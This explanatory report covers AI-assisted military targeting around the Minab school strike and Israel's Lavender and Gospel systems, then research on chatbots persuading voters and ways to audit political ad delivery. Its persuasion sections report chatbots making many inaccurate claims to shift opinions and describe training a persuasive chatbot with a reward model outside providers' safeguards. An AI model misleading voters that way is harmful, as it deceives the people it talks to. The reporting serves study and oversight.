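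The U.S. government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school in Iran, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. But *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found U.S. forces likely responsible. Cooper told senators that a U.S. bomb may have hit the school, according to Iran International's *نیویورکتایمز*, which relays a New York Times report.

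The explanation of how the school became a target comes mostly from anonymous officials who know the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the building as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

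The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder. U.S. doctrine includes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, called "target vetting". It is unclear whether Centcom did this check for the school.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven, which then recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

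The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that people created the error and failed to correct it, and that software probably passed it on quickly. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. It is also not known whether Claude processed this target. Several newspaper articles, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeat the claim that staff relied too heavily on AI, but they draw on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

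In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding or a court judgment. It doesn't depend on what the AI did, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or a program proposed it.

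The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft also calls for its release. By late November, there was still no sign that it had been published.

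### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

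At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours. The investigation also reported that the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 10 percent of them wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and checking each target's sex would have removed few of them.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither account can be confirmed, because the officers were anonymous and outsiders have not inspected the system. But even if the army is right about Lavender's purpose, the officers' claim that they spent about 20 seconds on each target could still be true.

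The Israeli army acknowledges using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The army says a person checks the system's recommendations.

Lists of AI failures in war often present disputed cases as settled. A table in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists a false-positive rate of 10 to 20 percent for Lavender, up to twice the figure in the 2024 investigation. The table also attributes a 2021 U.S. drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul to automated analysis. In its review, the U.S. Air Force instead blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved.

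### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The laws of war apply whether or not a commander uses AI. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch names two of the main duties, distinction and proportionality. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Software can help estimate how many people are in a building, but no formula determines how many deaths a military gain would justify.

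A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only ranks targets needs such a review, as a missile clearly does. A single review before purchase would have little value for software whose models and data keep changing.

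The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, has a similar gap. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define what is appropriate. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it requires senior officials to approve some of those that can select and attack targets without further human action. Maven doesn't fire weapons, and a commander chooses the coordinates for a Tomahawk, so Maven may face fewer checks than a drone that attacks by itself, even though it shapes almost every part of a strike.

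Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible but sets no other explicit limits on where in the kill chain they can use AI. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were systems that hunt for mines and intercept missiles, so an update based on them might still leave out software that recommends targets.

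International talks have also concentrated on weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block them. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, who chaired the meeting, called the mandate a "concrete result", while campaigners saw it as another delay. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the Minab strike, because a person approved the target.

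### Whether approval amounts to control

U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The Pentagon says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software.

Officials also see military value in speed. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Centcom, said AI gives commanders a "decision advantage" and that the system he helped to build could strike more than 1,000 targets a day. The opening attack was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A missile launcher destroyed in the first hour can't fire at a city or a ship, so a slower attack can also lead to deaths. Nobody has published an estimate of how many deaths the faster targeting prevented or caused.

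Critics answered these claims in September at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that a person who presses an approval button may not actually control the strike. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials later that month that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations.

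Hegseth and the witnesses can both be right, because a commander may be legally responsible for a strike without having had the time or information to judge it. Campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", whereas the U.S. phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment each system needs.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. The figure doesn't show how long anyone spent, because staff can prepare targets months in advance and several teams can work in parallel. Twenty teams would have nearly half an hour per target. At that pace, an overseer should still ask for the actual review times, the refusal rate and the results of tests with deliberately wrong targets.

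Reviewers also have to decide whether a legal strike is a good idea. War on the Rocks explains that in British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In its example, killing an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire might be lawful but end the talks. If the software has no information about the talks, it could rank him high on its list without accounting for that risk.

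### Proposals and the evidence for them

The least controversial proposal is to keep a record that investigators can follow. For each target, it should list the sources and their dates, any conflicts between the sources, the model version, the alternatives the model offered and the approver's reasons. The Kabul inquiry showed the value of such a record, because investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. But a record was not enough at Minab, where the analyst's warning was on file for almost seven years. The system also has to attach such warnings to the target and show them to the approver.

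Software could help by looking for contradictions. Some targeting experts suggest comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that these tools had already caught some anomalies, but judging how well they work would also require knowing how many wrong targets they missed.

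War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that challenges every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but does not test the idea. The red team should use separate sources, such as recent satellite images, to avoid sharing the blind spots of the system that made the recommendation. A reviewer should see the red team's objections before seeing the recommendation's score.

Another option is to make commanders compare alternatives. The screen might show a strike at night, a smaller weapon and no strike at all, each with its estimated harm and the evidence against it. This would counter what War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. The evidence is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing people the case for a second answer made them more cautious but no more accurate. Nobody appears to have published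 a test with real targeting staff.

After a strike, Mackiewicz would require reports on where the AI's choices worked or failed, and would have independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. The boards also need to find failures that nobody has reported. Cooper told senators that Minab was the only possible case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, but the UN mission also examined a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of strikes as well as those known to have gone wrong. As with test runs of a crisis model, about 300 strikes would be enough to detect an error rate of 1 percent.

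The most direct remedy is to limit the number of strikes to what the staff can review. If a proper check takes 30 minutes and ten teams each work 20 hours a day, they can approve at most 400 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 has to find 15 more teams or start the reviews earlier. At Centcom, cuts had reduced the team that works to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed about a week of continuous work to check the first day's targets. Nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had not involved those teams in the planning.

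No experiment shows how many civilian deaths a limit on tempo would prevent, and officials' accounts of the pressure before Minab are only indirect evidence. A limit could be dangerous if it delayed an attack on a launcher about to fire. Commanders could exempt moving or urgent targets and require a full review for fixed sites. The building in Minab had been in the target database for years, so there was time to check it before the war began.

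## Finding out how AI persuades voters

A campaign manager cannot read every reply a chatbot sends to thousands of voters, so they have to know in general how the system persuades people. Military officers are in a different position because they can look at each proposed target before a strike, though they often lack the time.

AI can do three jobs in a campaign. The first is choosing whom to address, usually by giving each voter a score. For example, a phone call might raise one voter's chance of turning out from 90 to 91 percent and another's from 40 to 45 percent. A program would rank the first voter higher if it scored voters by likely turnout, but the second higher if it scored them by the effect of a call. The campaign manager needs to know which score the program uses and whom it leaves out.

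AI can also write messages, which someone can review before they go out. It can hold conversations too, but these are much harder to review because the model responds to whatever the voter writes. Conversations are also more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent.

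### Training a chatbot to persuade

A developer can make a chatbot more persuasive without knowing what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues did so in three steps:

1. They asked people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot.
2. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far.
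3. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction.

The reward model predicts how far each of the 12 drafts would shift the voter, given the conversation so far, and the software sends the draft with the highest prediction. Suppose a voter says she is worried about her rent. One draft gives figures on house-building, another tells a story about a tenant, and a third asks about her landlord. If the predicted shifts are 4, 2 and 3 points, and the other nine drafts score lower, the software sends the figures. Nobody programmed the software to favour figures, and the reward model's output doesn't include a reason for its prediction.

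The gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their predicted effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a chatbot whose drafts are nearly identical gains little. This may explain why the method added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open models but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. With the method, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a commercial provider or being subject to its safeguards.

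### What made the chatbots more persuasive

To find out what mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the table, "post-training" means the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Added effect on opinions, in percentage points |
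|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Extra information about the person | 0.4 |

Giving the chatbots extra data about a person, such as their earlier opinion, age or party, had a small effect, which may surprise people who worry about campaigns tailoring messages to each voter. The experiment did not measure the effect of adapting during the conversation, because every chatbot could already respond to what the person wrote.

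The researchers also gave the model one of eight instructions at random. Asking it to use facts worked best, while asking it to appeal to moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked worse than giving it no tactic. They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. Telling the model to use facts may also change the tone and length of its replies, which the count of claims does not capture.

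The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as mostly accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the model had been told to use facts and 78 percent otherwise. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive shifted opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average shift was 9.4 points and the average conversation contained about 6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. The AI's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, but that comparison covered only 198 messages from one version of GPT-4o.

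The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of pushing a model to make many claims. A campaign that measures only opinion change would not notice them. Checking every claim would not catch every misleading argument, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, quoted in an AIhub article.

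### Looking for tactics nobody specified

Testing eight instructions can only reveal tactics the researchers had already listed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to find others. Their two experiments, with 19,145 participants, covered the US minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

The researchers first had a language model read small batches of conversations from more and less persuasive chatbots and suggest what might explain the difference. They compiled a list of ten tactics from the suggestions that kept recurring. A second model then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each tactic, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. Finally, they compared the ratings with how far people's opinions had moved on a five-point scale.

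Calls to action, such as asking the person to sign a petition, had the strongest link to persuasion. A one-point higher rating for calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change. Arguing against the person was associated with 0.33 points less change, and hedging with 0.12 points less. Named sources and numbers made no measurable difference.

These links do not show what caused what. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded, or argue because the person is resisting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that assign the tactics at random.

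The researchers did randomly assign one instruction, the same request for facts that had worked best in the earlier experiments. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The finding on sources and numbers does not directly contradict the earlier count of claims, since somebody can check a claim such as "rents rose after the reform" even though it contains no number or source. But the GPT-5 results show that a tactic that helps one model persuade can make another less persuasive, so a campaign that changes its model has to test its chatbot again.

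Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertising. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. For the minimum wage, a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with a result from an earlier study, which they adjusted to about 5.9 points.

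People gave the chatbots much more attention. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, about four times what a speaker can say in a minute. The comparison shows that a chatbot can have a larger effect on people who engage with it, but a campaign also has to consider how many people will engage.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Participants discussed a British policy issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

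| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves solved more puzzles afterwards.

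One reason may be that people cannot write as fast as the AI. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In some randomly chosen conversations, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

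This is better evidence than a correlation, because the AI's advantage vanished when the researchers changed the system. But they changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and long, fast replies may also persuade because they leave people less time to think of objections. The AI had also been told to use facts, so the experiment does not show which tactics it would have chosen by itself.

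Even if the claims are what persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues see several possible reasons. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An overseer should care which it is, because people impressed by the length of the list may have learned nothing, unlike those who found a convincing argument in it.

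Researchers can also test the role of facts by forbidding a chatbot to use them. Lin and colleagues did this in a set of election experiments published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues concluded that facts made the chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding facts might make a model worse at conversation in general, which would also make it less persuasive.

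Voters' complaints are unlikely to reveal a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. In the comparison with experts, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign also wants people to vote, donate or volunteer. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people to support causes such as nuclear disarmament, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. Signing a petition meant entering a name and email address on a real website. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

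Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who had. A chatbot that tries to get supporters to the polls may therefore work quite differently from one that tries to convert opponents, and auditors of one would learn little about the other.

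Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This result is weak evidence by itself, because with only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance.

The effects on opinions also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers who compared AI with experts contacted their participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation would therefore matter most shortly before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

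All these participants were paid, whereas a voter who gets a campaign text can ignore it and also hears from the other side. Nature Asia adds that the people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real election.

### The cost of telling voters

Voters may also resent a campaign that uses AI to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The imagined contact came from either a person or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

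People found contact from an AI less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, saw less benefit in the contact, felt it threatened their freedom more, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But they were just as willing to take part. An openly persuasive aim also made reactions more negative, but it did not make the negative effect of AI any larger.

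The experiment measured reactions to a description, and people might feel differently after a useful conversation. Labelling messages as AI-generated may also hurt the campaign's reputation without weakening the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Campaigns still have a reason to keep quiet about their chatbots, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out how the chatbots persuade people.

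### How campaigns use these tools

Most of what is public about campaigns' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, but regular use could mean anything from correcting a speech to planning a whole campaign.

When campaigns use AI to text voters, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and a chatbot takes over when the voter replies, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). One vendor, Convos, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 so far in 2026. Another, Vector Political, said 5 to 10 percent of people reply and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. By these figures, only 0.5 to 2 percent of the people contacted have a conversation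 that long.

Deseret News (2026) reports that a group aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations, about one for every 100 voters texted. If each conversation had been as persuasive as GPT-5's in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, with an effect of about 16 percentage points, around 1,600 people out of a million would have changed their position. The real number was probably lower, because many conversations may have been short and some people who replied may already have agreed. Either way, the change would be too small to detect in a test on a few thousand voters.

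Javaid reports that the chatbots also record what voters want from their representatives, and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. So even conversations that persuade nobody can influence whom a campaign contacts next and what it tells them.

It is not publicly known whether any campaign has trained a chatbot on measured changes in people's opinions. People devised the tactics that Convos has described. The company has its chatbots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, and it trains them on material such as the candidate's website and past remarks. Vendors say their clients avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and because they don't know how the public would react.

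A manager should therefore ask the vendor what its system maximises. Replies are easier to count than changed opinions, and a chatbot that maximises replies may learn to keep people texting without persuading them. If the software chooses among several drafts, the manager should have the vendor save the rejected ones. Comparing them with the messages voters received would show what the software tends to pick, such as drafts with more claims, flattery or calls to action. To find out whether that tendency also persuades voters, the campaign would have to turn it off in some randomly chosen conversations and survey people afterwards.

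## Auditing AI campaigning from outside

Regulators, journalists, rival candidates and voters usually can't ask the vendor for a chatbot's logs and rejected drafts, the way a campaign manager can. Each of them sees only a small part of what the campaign does.

AI campaigning is hard to audit from outside partly because two neighbours may get different messages. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, warned that a party could present itself to each voter as a single-issue party devoted to that voter's favourite issue. AI makes such tailoring cheaper. Greenwood (2026), in *The AI Election Ad Surge*, writes that campaigns are producing more versions of their advertisements at unprecedented speed. Chatbot conversations are also private, so outsiders can't compare them.

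Even the campaign doesn't fully control who sees its online advertisements. It chooses a target audience and a budget, but the budget rarely covers everyone in that audience. Whenever the platform can show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. On Facebook, the highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also favours advertisements it estimates are more relevant to the user. A campaign that wants to win over its opponents' supporters may therefore reach mostly its own supporters.

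### Buying advertisements to test a platform

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, tested this by becoming political advertisers themselves. Their main experiment had six steps:

1. Choose one advertisement for the Democrat Bernie Sanders, one for the Republican Donald Trump and a neutral one that encourages people to vote.
2. Use North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience with about as many Democrats as Republicans.
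3. Upload Democrats from one part of the state and Republicans from the other. Facebook told advertisers where viewers lived but not which party they supported, so the location now revealed the party.
4. Run all three advertisements at the same time, from the same account and with the same budget and goal, so that they face the same competition.
5. Repeat the test with the two parties' locations swapped.
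6. Compare the share of Democrats among the people who saw each advertisement.

A hypothetical example shows why the swap matters. An auditor runs a Democratic advertisement and a neutral one, first with Democrats in the west and Republicans in the east, then with the regions swapped.

| People reached | Democratic advertisement | Neutral advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| First run: Democrats in the west | 700 | 600 |
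| First run: Republicans in the east | 300 | 400 |
| Second run: Republicans in the west | 500 | 600 |
| Second run: Democrats in the east | 500 | 400 |
| Democrats in both runs | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

After the first run, even the neutral advertisement seems to favour Democrats, but only because both advertisements reached more people in the west. The second run cancels this out. To check whether chance could explain the remaining difference, the auditor calculates

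Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of Democrats, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of Democrats among all of them. Here p is 0.55 and Z is 0.10 / 0.0157, or about 6.4. Ali and colleagues required a Z above 2.576, which chance alone would exceed in either direction only 1 percent of the time. With 100 people per advertisement, the same percentages would give a Z of only 1.4. The formula also treats every viewer as independent, although early clicks may influence whom the algorithm chooses next, so an auditor should repeat the whole purchase several times.

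In the real experiment, Democrats made up about 69 percent of the people who saw the Sanders advertisement, 47 percent for the neutral one and 39 percent for Trump's. Ali and colleagues then ran three advertisements that looked identical to users but whose links took Facebook's software to Sanders' website, Trump's website or neutral voting information. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook must have based it partly on the advertisements' content and not only on how users reacted.

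It also cost more to reach users on the other side politically. By the end of a week-long test, reaching a thousand liberal users cost $21 for the Sanders advertisement and over $40 for Trump's. A campaign might never notice the difference, because Facebook did not break down its reports by political leaning.

The researchers spent less than $14,000, and their findings cover only their own advertisements. They found no significant skew when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. The results are from 2019, and the algorithm may have changed since then.

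### A newer audit without buying anything

*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements from the 2024 European elections. It used only advertisements that were not targeted by gender, and compared populist parties with others, controlling for content, timing, age targeting and country.

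The gap between the male and female shares of viewers was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties, so the male share was only about 3 points higher, not the 6 points given in the abstract.

This method covers real campaigns in 25 countries, but it can't isolate the algorithm's effect as well as matched purchases can. A party that targeted football fans might reach more men without selecting a gender, and controls for age would not fully correct for that. *The direct democracy paradox* (2025) cites an earlier study that found Meta's algorithm favoured populist parties' advertisements in Germany's 2021 election.

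### Archives, data requests, volunteers and test accounts

Bär and colleagues could do their study because Meta kept a public archive. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to archive the advertisements they show, with the sponsor, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached. Researchers can use an archive to find out whether a party makes contradictory promises, but not which individuals saw each promise or why the algorithm showed it to them. The archives also don't include conversations with chatbots.

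Archives can also be hard to search. The rights group Liberties searched TikTok's archive for 2026 advertisements before Hungary's April election. The names of the two main rivals, Viktor Orbán and Péter Magyar, produced no results, while "Fidesz", Orbán's party, produced 29 (*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*, 2026). TikTok bans political advertising, so there may have been little to find, but the archive was too unreliable for anyone to be sure.

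The DSA also lets researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data from large platforms to study risks to society, including risks to elections. Such data could show how an algorithm ranked advertisements, which outsiders can otherwise only infer. But platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The right covers only large platforms, so researchers can't use it to request the text conversations that a small vendor's chatbot has with voters.

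Volunteers can donate data about what they see. The monitoring group Who Targets Me, for example, offers a browser extension that collects political advertisements from users' screens. Donated data can reveal advertisements that a platform has failed to label, but volunteers tend to be more interested in politics than other voters, and a browser extension misses what people see in phone apps.

Donated transcripts are the most direct evidence of how a chatbot talks to real voters. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) could quote from one voter's hours-long conversation with ChatGPT about his ballot only because he shared it. Few people are likely to do this, and those who don't realise that a chatbot has influenced them have little reason to. A transcript also doesn't show what the system told other people.

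Finally, auditors can pose as users. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) describes a large audit of search results before Switzerland's 2023 election. Measures of politicians' presentation in the search results explained 6 to 8 percent of the variation in votes, but this may be because popular politicians get better search results. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to separate the algorithm's bias from society's.

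Before the 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI chatbots and search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic objected that part of the testing had used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

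Such tests can find wrong deadlines, but a short question doesn't show how a chatbot persuades someone over an hour. An auditor could adapt Ali and colleagues' method by having two testers send a campaign's chatbot the same messages, one posing as a pensioner and the other as a student. If the chatbot promised the same funds to pensioners in one conversation and to students in the other, the auditor would have evidence of deception. The auditor would need many pairs to allow for random variation in the answers, and the testers would have to get onto the campaign's contact list without the system recognising them as testers.

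### What the EU requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and disclose who paid for them and how much. It also recognises that delivery algorithms can have effects the sponsor did not intend.

Advertisers and platforms may use personal data to target or deliver political advertisements online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health. They must also explain whom they targeted and why, and whether they used AI to target or deliver the advertisement. Journalists, vetted researchers, civil society groups, election observers and political actors can ask for this information free of charge. Fines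 can reach 6 percent of annual income or worldwide turnover.

The duty to disclose AI covers its use in targeting and delivery, so voters would not learn from that disclosure that AI had written the message. The EU AI Act separately requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, but its stricter duties for systems meant to influence votes don't apply yet. The advertising regulation defines political advertising broadly enough to include paid messages, but it is unclear how an archive would record a conversation that is different for every voter.

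A planned European archive would collect political advertisements from all platforms and keep them for seven years. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, a pilot version was due to open for voluntary use on 12 October 2026. Publishers don't have to use the archive until its official launch, and the European Commission had not set a date for the launch.

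Some countries also lacked anyone to enforce the rules. Liberties reports that Hungary had not named an authority by January 2026, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa described the same problem before Bulgaria's election in April.

### What happened when Meta and Google left

Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in September 2025, and Meta followed in October. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cited "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google argued that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, according to Reporter.gr's *TTPA*.

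Google and Meta's ban on political ads in the EU made campaigns harder to follow. Google deleted seven years of its European political ad archive, and Meta merged its own into a general archive that is harder to use. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) examined what Dutch campaigns disclosed themselves during the 2025 election and found that only 43 of 65 named the media they had used. Auditors can also no longer openly buy matched political ads on Facebook in the EU, so they can't repeat the 2019 experiment there.

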